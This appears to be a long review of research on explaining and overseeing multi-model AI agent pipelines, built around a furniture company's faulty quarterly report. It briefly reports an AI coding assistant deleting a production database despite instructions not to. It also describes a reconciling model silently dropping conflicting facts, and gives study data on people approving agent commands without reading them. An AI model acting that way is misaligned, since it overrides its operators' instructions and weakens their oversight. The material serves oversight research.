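All the traces in the test came from answering questions, which suits the method because a question divides neatly into requirements. A requirement such as "Find the quarter's current liabilities" is easier to assess than "Write a fair summary of the company's position", which is the requirement that covers the word "comfortably". The researchers see no obstacle to using the method on other tasks but have not yet tried it.

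The 32 traces in the human sample also come from only 12 questions, with up to three agents answering each, so the sample is effectively smaller than 32. The effects on people's ratings were still large enough to detect, but the sample can't show how the method performs on rare or unusual failures.

By design, the method doesn't assess whether the agent's answer is right. If the ledger contained a wrong figure for September, the report would still label the requirement Externally Grounded, as the method's rules require. The method also can't recover anything missing from the log. If the company's software stored the two amounts but not the date of the balance sheet, the requirement about September would remain Ungrounded even when the figures were correct. The finance director would get the same warning every quarter and soon ignore it.

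### What handoffs would need

Neither of the two agents the researchers built is a team of models. The method keeps a single record of the information "the agent" has, but in a pipeline each model has different information. The table follows the requirement about 30 September through the autumn run.

| Model | What it did | What it had received |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching model | Passed on 48 and 32 | A row dated 30 June |
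| Ratio model | Divided 48 by 32 | Two figures without a date |
| Writing model | Wrote "comfortably" | A ratio of 1.5 |
| Checking model | Approved the draft | The draft and the ratios |

All four models treated the figures as September's, but only the fetching model could have detected the error. The method would have to record separately what each model received. Otherwise, the narrative might wrongly attribute the error to the ratio model ignoring a date it never received.

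The method would also need a rule for messages between models. Suppose the fetching model adds the note "September figures attached". The note comes from outside the ratio model, so it looks like external evidence, but it is only a claim generated by another model. A separate variable for reports from other models would solve this, but it would double the number of combinations from eight to sixteen. The program could then trace each report back through the handoffs and accept it only if the chain ends at a tool output that supports it. In this example, the chain ends at a row dated 30 June, so the program would reject the note.

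Some requirements for a handoff do not appear in the user's request. For example, a user who asks for "the current ratio" would not think to specify that the assets and liabilities must have the same date. A developer would have to write such conditions for each handoff. The method is also harder to apply when models run at the same time, because it uses an agent's next action to infer what the agent treats as settled, and a parallel run has no single next action.

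Researchers have developed some of what a reliable explanation needs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, covers records of communication between agents, graphs linking evidence to the claims it supports, and records of where an agent's memories came from, but it describes the field as fragmented. Nobody has yet shown that the reports are as faithful for runs with several models as for runs with one.

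### Should a language model write the explanation?

Some researchers object to the whole approach. Montese, Alvarez-Napagao and Gimenez-Abalos argue that widespread reliance on language models in explaining agents is "polluting the definition of explanation". Under the definition at stake, given in *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), explaining a behaviour means selecting and presenting its causes in answer to a why-question. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* makes a similar point about models that account for their own output. It proposes calling these accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe.

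By Montese's definition, a trace narrative is often not an explanation. For example, "The database returned 48 and 32, and the pipeline then reported a ratio of 1.5" describes a sequence of events. The method never tests the causal question of whether a different row would have led to a different sentence.

Montese and colleagues have explained a self-driving car's behaviour without a language model. Their software uses recorded drives to estimate how likely the car is to fulfil a goal, such as avoiding a collision, from a given situation. It can answer "Why did the car stop?" by naming the goal that stopping served, with a figure for how reliable the answer is. The method requires a list of possible goals and many observations of similar situations, which a company seldom has for a pipeline that writes one report a quarter.

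An engineer can change one input to a language model, rerun the model twenty times and measure the effect, however the model was trained. Montese therefore gives a weak reason for doubting that agents built on language models allow reliable causal accounts at all, which is that training teaches such models to predict the next word rather than to learn meaning.

Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, warn that turning the output of explanation methods into fluent prose can increase overreliance without improving understanding. They would rather use language models as devil's advocates that draw attention to an explanation's weak points. Cano Cordoba (2026), in *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time*, adds that these models tend to avoid conflict, which is a problem when they have to report a mistake.

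*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* describes an audit that found serious failures of this kind. Three language models explained the actions of an agent working with data from the German electricity grid. The researchers fed the agent false readings, off by 600 megawatts at each step, and the models flagged them in none of their 30 explanations. In a separate test, the models justified plainly wrong actions in 80 to 95 percent of cases. The audit used older models and a prompt that encouraged agreement, so the rates may not apply to current systems. It also did not test whether a simple program would have detected the false readings.

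The best reply to these objections is that a language model need not produce the whole explanation. In the Sapienza method, a program checks the pointers and assigns the labels, and anyone can inspect its rules. This also answers a worry in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) about who explains the larger model that explains a smaller one, since a program that looks up a line in a log does not itself need an explainer. *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly, using a formal description of the robot's domain to keep the content consistent and a language model to word it.

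The reply has limits, because several steps still depend on a model's judgement.

| Task | Who does it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the goal | Language model | It leaves out the date |
| Judging what the agent treats as settled | Language model | It misreads the next action |
| Checking that a pointer leads to a suitable entry | Program | The entry exists but doesn't support the claim |
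| Assigning the label | Program | The label is wrong if the entries are |
| Writing the narrative | Language model | It leaves out or softens a warning |

The optional check on whether a passage implies a requirement needs a judgement about meaning, which a log lookup cannot provide. The paper also describes no program that compares the finished narrative with the report. In a pipeline like the furniture company's, ordinary code could do more of the work, such as comparing two dates or blocking a narrative that leaves out one of the report's warnings.

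Even where an explanation still relies on a model's judgement, the pointers give the reader something to check. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that a system is explainable to the extent that people can use what it offers to coordinate, check and repair what is going on. A finance director who clicks on the ratio and sees a row dated 30 June can check the figure without trusting the narrator.

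For agents that run on explicit rules, software can compute an explanation without a language model. The *Programme* of EMAS 2026, a workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, includes one such tool, Ex-Plan. It answers questions like "Why did the agent do X rather than Y?" by finding the few events in the trace that made Y impossible. This works because each of the agent's plans lists the conditions under which it applies. The furniture company's writing model has no such list of conditions for choosing the word "comfortably", so the trace contains no event that ruled out "adequately".

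Explaining what would have happened under different conditions requires new runs as well as the old record. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues use a language model to test changes in a simulator, such as removing something from the scene, and to write the explanation from the results. The furniture company could do the same with the reruns its engineer already makes. "With September's figures, the word 'comfortably' appeared in 1 of 20 reruns" would be an explanation in Montese's sense, and the finance director could ask to see the twenty drafts.

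## What can be built into a pipeline so that it can be explained?

A narrative written from a trace can include the date of the balance sheet only if the pipeline stored that date. Builders therefore have to decide before a run what the pipeline will record and what it will not do. The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What it records or constrains | Main readers | Main cost | Evidence so far |
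|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard log | Each model call and tool call, with times | Engineers | Private data may end up in the log | A comparison of six formats on made-up examples |
| Provenance graph | Where each figure came from and where it went | Engineers, auditors | Developers have to connect every step | A demonstration on a 3D-printing workflow |
| Responsibility record | Who built or runs each component, and what they could foresee | Managers, investigators | Testing combinations of components in advance | A monitor that predicts failed runs |
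| System of blocks | The parts of the system, with rules that can stop or override them | Users, developers | A developer has to describe the system and keep the description current | A loan-approval prototype |
| Consensus of models | Several independent answers to one question | Experts, auditors | Several model calls in place of one | Worked examples |
| Explanation packet | A signed summary of each run, which a program checks before release | A different view for each reader | Not yet measured | None yet |

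### Common formats for logs

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does as it runs, now includes a vocabulary for language models and agents. It records each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span, or timed step, according to *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026). Producing the quarterly report would create at least nine spans: four agent invocations, four model calls and a database query.

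The standard fields for a model call, according to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), include the provider, the model requested, the model that answered, and the amount of text in and out. An engineer can use these to find a slow step or notice that the provider switched models. They don't include what the models wrote, and capturing that is optional, as the software vendor TrueFoundry points out. With the default settings, the furniture company's log could record that the fetching model queried the database but not that the database returned June's figures.

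The vocabulary in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* may still change, because the document has the status "Development". It says existing tools should not change the version they use by default, so two agents in one pipeline could use different names for the same field.

Logs can also be hard to connect. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs afterwards. Passing a shared trace identifier with each message would make this much easier. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, the commands for recording spans do nothing if the machine doesn't have OpenTelemetry. The agent can therefore keep working without the logging tool, but the company might not discover until after a failure that it has no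 trace.

Even a log that records every action may not show who authorized each one. In July 2025, an AI coding assistant on the Replit platform deleted a production database despite instructions not to make such changes. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) uses this incident to examine what an investigator could reconstruct from logs in six formats, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon.

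| What the investigator looks for | In the quarterly report | Formats with a full record |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The request for third-quarter figures | 5 of 6 |
| The policy that applied | Any rule on when to write "comfortably" | 3 of 6 |
| Who was operating the agent | The login behind the request | 5 of 6 |
| What the agent had permission to do | Read the accounts database | 5 of 6 |
| The model's reasoning | Why it chose "comfortably" | 0 of 6 |
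| The action | The database query | 6 of 6 |
| The state afterwards | The saved report | 3 of 6 |

Counting a partial record as half, two formats covered 86 percent of the seven items, two covered 71 percent and two covered 43 percent. These scores are not a ranking of vendors, because Solozobov used only one example per format, all written to demonstrate Solozobov's own software, and a gap may come from the example rather than the format. The zero for reasoning also depends on a strict definition, which excludes the routing and tool-call records that some vendors keep.

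### A provenance record for one figure

Provenance is a record of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it. PROV, a standard from the web standards body W3C, describes it with three kinds of item: entities (data), activities (which use or produce data) and agents (the people or software responsible). *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to cover prompts, model calls and responses. A record in this style for the current ratio in the autumn report might look like this:

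| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Figure | Current ratio, 1.5 |
| Generated by | Division of 48 by 32, on 15 October at 09:14 |
| Attributed to | Ratio model |
| Model call | The prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings |
| Used | Current assets of €48 million, current liabilities of €32 million |
| Derived from | Balance sheet of 30 June, in the accounts database |
| Retrieved by | Fetching model, with a query for "the latest closed quarter" |
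| Used by | Writing model, checking model |
| Period requested | Quarter ending 30 September |
| Compared with the ledger | No |

The builder has to give the last entry its own field to show when a check is missing, because a graph of events contains no link for a check that never took place.

An engineer can follow the links backward from the word "comfortably" to the June balance sheet. She can also follow them forward from that balance sheet to list every figure and sentence that depended on it. The company would need that list if its accountants later found a mistake in June's figures.

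To capture such a record, a developer adds a line of code above each tool and sends each model call through a wrapper, which saves the prompt, the response and the model's settings. Souza and colleagues demonstrate this on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, an agent built on GPT-4o chooses among control options, and its choice influences the next one. A print can have thousands of layers, so an early mistake can affect many later decisions. The graph lets a user trace a bad decision to its prompt, its sensor data and the decisions before it. The live link between sensors and simulation was still under development, so the demonstration shows that such tracing is possible, but not how often it leads people to the right cause.

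*From Agent Traces to Trust* points out a more basic limit of PROV. Links such as "used" and "derived from" carry over to agents unchanged, but the standard has no direct way to express that evidence supports or contradicts a claim. To establish that, a person or program has to compare the content of the evidence with the claim. Ordinary code can compare 30 June with 30 September and add a "contradicts" link. Deciding whether a ratio of 1.5 supports the word "comfortably" takes judgement, and a link that records the judgement should also record who or what made it.

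### From provenance to responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records that help to settle who is responsible when a pipeline causes harm. Their provenance attaches to people and components more than to single figures. A register lists each party, such as a developer or a platform operator, with the models and tools it built or maintains. For each harm, the record then needs evidence of how much each party contributed and whether it could have foreseen the harm. The contribution is a difference between two probabilities:

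κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here p is the party, ω is the harm, τ is the run as it happened, and τ₋ₚ is the same run with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralized. Foreseeability is a yes-or-no question of whether a reasonably informed person in that role should have anticipated the harm, so a developer can't escape responsibility by neglecting to test. If the harm was foreseeable, the party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ. Otherwise it is zero. Any remainder goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or certification, and all the shares add up to 1.

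Suppose the furniture company's pipeline was certain to publish a false ratio in October. The chance would have been 20 percent if the engineer had put the date in the query, and 60 percent if the head of risk had required a check against the ledger. Their contributions are the reductions in that chance, 0.8 and 0.4. If both could have foreseen the problem, the engineer is twice as responsible as the head of risk. But the rules don't determine what share of the responsibility belongs to institutions. The engineer, the head of risk and institutions could have shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, or 40, 20 and 40 percent, and both divisions would satisfy the rules.

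The formula also fails for the report with two errors, June's figures and a wrong margin. Removing either error alone changes nothing, so the formula would set both contributions to zero and assign all the responsibility to institutions. Hu and colleagues regard κ as a guide to the evidence investigators should look for, and it works better for that than for calculating responsibility.

The full scheme gives each party a separate score on each of several dimensions, such as law, standards and professional duty, and the people governing the system choose how to weight the dimensions. Hu and colleagues expect disputes over the weights but prefer open disputes to value judgements hidden inside a single score.

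Their proof of concept is a monitor that reads a run as it unfolds and estimates the risk that the run will soon fail. It does not compute any shares. A program converts each step into a fixed set of fields, and a small trained model reduces these to a symbol for a recurring kind of event. Other models then estimate the risk from the sequence of symbols. On four benchmarks, including web browsing and customer service, every trained version did much better than chance.

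One version of the monitor sorts unfinished runs into states that a person can read. In the web tasks, returning to the home page early carried a risk of 0.86, clicking repeatedly without typing 0.52, and searching for something specific to the task 0.04. A company could use these warnings to pause a run. The warnings are weaker evidence of what is to blame, because an earlier problem may have led to the risky state. Hu and colleagues interpret one state, a badly aimed search, as a sign that the search tool's developer had failed to set proper limits. But the monitor had no data on what the developer did, and nobody reran the task with different limits.

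### A system of blocks

A record of one run doesn't show how the whole system is put together. *MATCH* (Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken, 2025) represents a system as a chain of structural blocks, such as a dataset, a model or a rule. Explanatory blocks attach to them and answer users' questions. In the paper's loan-approval example, several models assess an application and another block combines their answers. A user can ask why the system rejected an application, what would happen with a different income, what change would reverse the decision, or how similar applicants fared.

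The design has five layers:

1. A developer links parts of the existing code to structural blocks.
2. The software turns these blocks into an interface that other programs can call.
3. Explanatory blocks, such as LIME or SHAP, use that interface.
4. A screen shows both kinds of block.
5. People and language-model assistants question the system through the same blocks.

Explaining the whole chain can correct an explanation that is accurate for one model but misleads the applicant. Suppose a model would approve her if she earned another €200 a month, but a later rule would reject her because she has been in her job for less than a year. An explanation of the model alone would lead her to seek an extra €200 that wouldn't help. If the rule is visible as a block, a user or an assistant can take it into account.

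Some structural blocks control the system by rejecting unsuitable inputs, overriding an output or shutting the system down. The furniture company could filter the ratio model's inputs to reject any figure with a missing or wrong date. This filter would have stopped the autumn report before anyone had to explain it.

The developer decides which parts to expose, so the diagram may leave out a step that matters. It can also go out of date if the code changes and nobody updates the chain. Vanbrabant and colleagues built their prototype for data in tables and report no user study. The prototype's explanatory blocks suit a model that predicts approval or rejection better than one that writes sentences. A planner that changes its route in every run would also need a new diagram for each one.

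### Does disagreement between models explain anything?

In *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning*, Bandara, Hewa and colleagues (2025) give several models the same task without letting them see each other's answers. Another model then compares the answers and writes the final one. The system keeps all the original answers, and Bandara and colleagues argue that being able to see where they differ makes the result explainable.

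In one example, three models graded gum inflammation in a photograph from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The table compares some of their grades with the clinical observation.

| | Observed | Pixtral | Qwen2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth 13 (upper jaw) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tooth 22 (upper jaw) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lower jaw | Six inflamed teeth | No answer | No answer | All six found, four with the right grade |

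The majority was wrong about tooth 13, and the model in the minority was right about every upper tooth. For the lower jaw, the reconciling model labelled Llama's findings less reliable "due to model disagreement", but the other two models had given no answer, so there was no disagreement. It also repeated Llama's mistake of listing tooth 13 in the lower jaw, where no tooth has that number. Its advice to have a clinician look again was still sensible. The disagreement was useful for deciding where to look, but it did not reliably show which model was right.

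Disagreement also doesn't show why a model gave its answer. In a psychiatric example, two models diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder and the third answered "Unknown". The reconciling model wrote, "Maybe the model is more cautious or requires more symptoms." This was a guess, because the diagnosing models were told to return only a diagnosis and its code, without reasons.

A reader of the final text may not learn that the models' drafts conflicted. For a news podcast, one model wrote that hundreds of border agents could go to Charlotte, while the other two wrote "scores". The final script uses "scores" and doesn't mention the difference. The model that reconciled the drafts had instructions to rely only on them, drop conflicting items and leave out citations. Only someone with access to the stored drafts, such as an auditor, can find the discrepancy. Bandara and colleagues report fewer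 hallucinated statements than with a single model, but they give no count for the podcasts.

Agreement is reassuring only if the models tend to make different mistakes. If three models each err 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in only 2.8 percent of cases. But three writing models that all receive a ratio of 1.5 will make the same mistake and describe June's finances. The furniture company would pay for four model calls instead of one at that step, and the false date would still get through. The design would be more useful for checking the wording. If one model wrote "comfortably" and two wrote "adequately", the finance director would know that she might want to choose the word herself.

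### Transparency across a system's life

*Transparency in Agentic AI* groups measures for making a pipeline explainable by when they apply. At design time, builders decide what to record, who may see it and how long to keep it. During a run, software records the plan, tool calls, memory and any rules triggered, and checks for gaps in the record. Afterwards, each decision gets a "Minimal Explanation Packet". When the system is retired, the company must document why it keeps or deletes these records.

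The packet contains a summary of the plan (including options the agent rejected), tool inputs and outputs, references to the evidence, the rules that applied, digital signatures and times. The survey proposes that a program check four things before releasing a decision: that the signatures are present, that the record hasn't changed since the run, that the plan matches what the agent did, and that any measured differences between groups of people stay within a limit. If a check fails, the program withholds the decision and alerts a person.

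The survey also offers a simple score for whether an answer's sources are real:

score = sources that are both cited and retrieved ÷ sources cited

The autumn report could get a perfect score despite its error, because it would cite the balance sheet of 30 June, which the fetching model did retrieve. The signatures would be valid and the plan would match the run. To catch the error, the company would have to add its own rule that the source's date must match the period requested.

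Different readers would see different views of the same record, and an auditor's view would include the signed evidence. The survey describes the framework as conceptual. It calls for studies that compare packets with raw traces and with no explanation, and for measurements of the extra storage and running time.

### Flexibility, privacy, cost and closed models

Fixed flows are easier to explain partly because there is less to test. Hu and colleagues want builders to test every combination of components that could run together before deployment. The four models in the quarterly report always run together, so they form only one combination. A planner that can choose freely among 20 tools has more than a million. Limiting it to, say, five approved routes would make full testing possible, and the explanation would need to cover only which route the planner took and why. However, the planner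 couldn't improvise a new route when circumstances change, for example when the company buys a Polish subsidiary.

Full logging creates a privacy problem because prompts and tool results contain whatever the pipeline handled. If the fetching model can reach the payroll, its log may contain salaries that everyone with access to the log can read. Automatic redaction only partly solves this. *EffGen* removes access keys and known patterns of secrets before writing a log entry, but it can miss salaries because they have no pattern that distinguishes them from other numbers.

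A company can instead leave the sensitive row in the database and store its identifier with a hash, a short code computed from the row's contents. An auditor with access to the database can recompute the hash to confirm that the row hasn't changed. This works less well for short values such as salaries, because anyone could hash every likely salary and look for a match. If the company has to delete the row, the hash remains but the auditor has nothing to compare it with.

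Storing text is a small part of the cost. A trace of 250,000 tokens takes up only about a megabyte, so a thousand of them would fit on a laptop. Connecting every step, testing combinations and having people read the records cost much more. Hu and colleagues respond to the cost objection by arguing that a lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than a lack of record-keeping does, and they draw a parallel with self-driving cars. That may be true of the market as a whole, but a small furniture maker still has to pay for the same safeguards as a bank. That cost is a reason to start with the figures that readers rely on most.

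Because the writing model is closed, the company can record what it sent to the model and what came back, but not what happened in between. It can, however, reduce the number of decisions that depend on such a model. Dividing 48 by 32 takes one line of ordinary code, which anyone can inspect, so the ratio model is unnecessary. The company could also set a rule that the report may use "comfortably" only if current assets, without unsold furniture, exceed current liabilities. The rule and the figures that met it would then explain the word. The rule would sometimes be too strict, for instance when customers have already ordered most of the unsold furniture. The accountant would then have to decide whether to allow an exception and record her reason.

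## When and how should a person who is not watching be informed?

When a warning about the June balance sheet reaches the furniture company's finance director, she knows less about the figures than the accountant who used to compile them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this problem as "Oversight degrades the overseer". Automation leaves people least prepared for rare and difficult events, which is when they most need to step in. An explanation therefore has to supply some of the missing knowledge and arrive while the reader can still act on it.

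In *AI CHAOS!*, a CHI 2026 workshop proposal, Khadar, Cecil and colleagues (2026) adopt a demanding definition of human oversight, under which someone must be prepared and empowered to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. They warn that badly designed oversight can create a false sense of safety because everyone believes that someone is checking.

### How often people step in

The best figures on what people do with running agents come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

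A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them. Comparing commands with plans is more informative, since the same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. They may read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A user can reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, which seldom happens with a single command.

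Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. That is plausible, but users who approve every action can refuse at the prompt and have little need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise somewhat as approvals fell, even if nobody monitored more closely.

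People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stalled or doing too much. A language model classified these reasons, and the data come from one company's product. The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it.

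The data from Anthropic's other customers are less reassuring, because people were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. So people are less likely to take part in the runs that are hardest to reconstruct afterwards.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked whether reviewers relax as they get used to agents. They analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly judged code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half, and reviewers left fewer comments on the code. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the change.

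Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation but cannot rule out that the agents' code improved. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change.

### Before the run: showing the plan

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. An explanation can support any of them, but its timing determines what the reader can still change. The finance director's options might look like this.

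| When | What she reads | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before | "The pipeline will request the latest closed quarter" | Ask for 30 September by name |
| During | "You asked for 30 September, but this balance sheet is from 30 June" | Stop the run, or wait for the accountants |
| After | "The ratio of 1.5 uses figures from 30 June" | Hold back the report |

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of explanation before a run. Its 13 participants, recruited at an industry research lab, each received eight questions that needed several agents, such as what the average tuition is at the top universities. A planner had already divided each question into steps, and the plan could contain errors. Participants saw the plan as a diagram, with a box for each agent's step and lines for the data passing between steps. They had to correct the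 plan and get the right answer.

Each participant used two versions of the software. In the basic version, participants could ask the planner to rewrite the whole plan or edit single steps by hand. The advanced version also let them select part of the plan and describe a change to it, or merge and split steps with the model's help. Participants produced slightly better plans with the basic tools, although He and colleagues had expected the advanced tools to produce better ones. However, merging and splitting took less mental effort than editing by hand, and commenting on a selected part reduced the number of exchanges with the planner.

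Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect and clean up the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. In 169 of the 178 written messages to the planner, participants told it what to do, and in the other nine they described something that had gone wrong. Participants compared rewriting the whole plan to rolling dice, because it took little effort but might spoil parts that were already right.

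As the sessions went on, participants trusted the model-assisted tools more and checked them less. Early on they examined intermediate results, but later they accepted answers that looked plausible. He and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. Each participant spent between 70 and 171 minutes in the study, so a director who reads one plan a quarter would not tire in the same way. The study had no version without a visible plan, so it can't show whether seeing the plan helped.

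A user has reason to reread a plan after correcting it, because a correct instruction could still produce a broken plan. In a separate test without participants, plans for mathematics problems led to the right answer 54.5 percent of the time when the planner rewrote only a selected part without seeing the rest, compared with 84 percent when it rewrote the whole plan. When the instruction was to add a missing step, the figures were 13 and 86 percent.

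Plans also leave out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single tool call. "Fetch the figures, calculate the ratios, write the report, check it" was a good plan for the autumn report, and the finance director could have objected only if it had included the wording of the query. Because the furniture company's flow is fixed, she would also see the same plan every quarter and would probably stop reading it within a year.

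### During the run: requests and live progress

Anthropic tested permission requests on 1,053 paid professional testers doing coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

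An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Of the commands it missed, only six had been refused by a tester, so the two combined would have stopped 943. Anthropic has since made this check the default for many users, which means far fewer people are now asked to approve each command. The agent goes back to asking after the check blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session.

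Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison to justify this change. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and developers may take more care with their employer's database. Still, the gap is too large for these objections to explain entirely. The study shows that people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. It did not compare different wordings, so a request that stated the consequence ("This will delete the customer records") might work better.

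Watching is not much more dependable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to run three tasks at once with an agent that operates a web browser. The agent displayed its plan, a description of each action and a live view of the browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task produced a wrong answer.

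In six of those attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct price. Washington State residents pay a different price, but the agent also assumed that the family lived outside the state. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked them and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

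Many runs also leave little time for inspection. In Claude Code, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, although about one in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) observes that tools for overseeing agents generally assume users have the time and motivation to inspect deliberately, whereas someone waiting for an agent is idle for a short, unpredictable time. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an earlier comparison of ways to oversee such agents found that the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on how well users could correct them.

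For a pipeline that runs unattended, this evidence favours an alert that appears only when something specific is wrong. A mismatch between 30 June and 30 September is a suitable trigger because the finance director can understand it without having followed the run. She would also have a reason to read the alert, since she would get none in most quarters. The drawback is that somebody has to anticipate the mismatch.

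### After the run: summaries and traces

Many of the participants in the aquarium study wanted to leave the agent working and come back later, and several found its record too wordy and repetitive when they did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tested three shorter ways to present a finished run:

- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main actions.
- **Citation:** a written answer with links to the screenshots that support it.
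- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, and a list of the assumptions the agent had made.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with citations and 65 percent with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, about nine minutes per wrong answer.

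These percentages represent 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each design had its own questions, so easier errors might account for part of the difference. The researchers also wrote the summaries by hand, and a language model writing them might leave out the assumption that mattered.

The participants' reasons are more informative than the scores. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others were reassured that there was evidence, even when they had not opened all of it. A flowchart of the autumn report would encourage the same mistake, because fetching, calculating, writing and checking is the right order, while the specification would at least have a line for the date.

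In the final study, another group of 12 used an interface that combined the specification with easier access to the full record. They found errors faster than with the original display (Hedges' g = −0.65, meaning the average time was 0.65 standard deviations lower), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). Twelve people are too few to reliably detect a moderate improvement in accuracy. The evidence that misplaced confidence rose is stronger, but it also needs a larger sample.

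*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a test fail, and sometimes had a defect that no visible check caught. The researchers recorded participants' actions, eye movements and heart activity as well as their answers.

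Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some had run only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others had misread evidence that was on the screen. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish feeling vigilant, behaving vigilantly and evaluating the part of the work that matters. A finance director who reads the report twice would feel and behave vigilantly but would still not discover that the balance sheet was from June.

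In interviews that preceded the experiment, one of 12 regular AI users recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". Failures can restore a reader's attention, but this should not require publishing something false. Making a silent error visible, for instance by having the report fail a date check, would have the same effect earlier.

Another approach is to search the record for decisions the user never saw. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for monitors that search long runs for consequential choices the agent did not mention and locate the evidence a user would need to verify them. The estimated child's ticket is one such choice. A short list of these choices would suit someone returning to a finished run better than a full account, if the monitor finds the right ones.

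### XAgen: a tool for people who repair pipelines

*XAgen*, by researchers at Adobe and two universities, deals specifically with several agents working in sequence. The researchers interviewed 12 practitioners in their own multinational organisation: seven developers, two research scientists, an engineering manager and two experts in other fields with little AI background. All of them described a steep learning curve. One estimated that somebody would need a week to install the software and get started. Another sometimes waited ten minutes for a run to finish before finding out whether a fix had worked.

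Interviewees also said that agents carry on after something has gone wrong, and that only a person who knows the field can tell whether the output is any good. They asked for a clean display of the logs, a way to tell which agent had caused a failure, and checks on what each agent produced. The resulting tool has three functions:

1. **A visual log.** The tool turns the raw log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. Each part lights up as it runs, and users can replay earlier runs.
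2. **Human feedback.** Users comment on the output of any step, change an agent's instructions and run the pipeline again.
3. **Automatic error detection.** A language model compares each output with the goal of its task and with users' earlier comments. It gives a score and a reason, and the flowchart shows each step's average score over time.

Eight colleagues tried the tool. Four had extensive experience of building AI systems, and the other four had less or none. They received two pipelines that the researchers had deliberately configured badly, one for improving a web page and one for writing the related-work section of an academic paper. Each person used the new tool for one task, and the raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial dashboard for developers, for the other. The researchers varied the order. Each session lasted 20 minutes.

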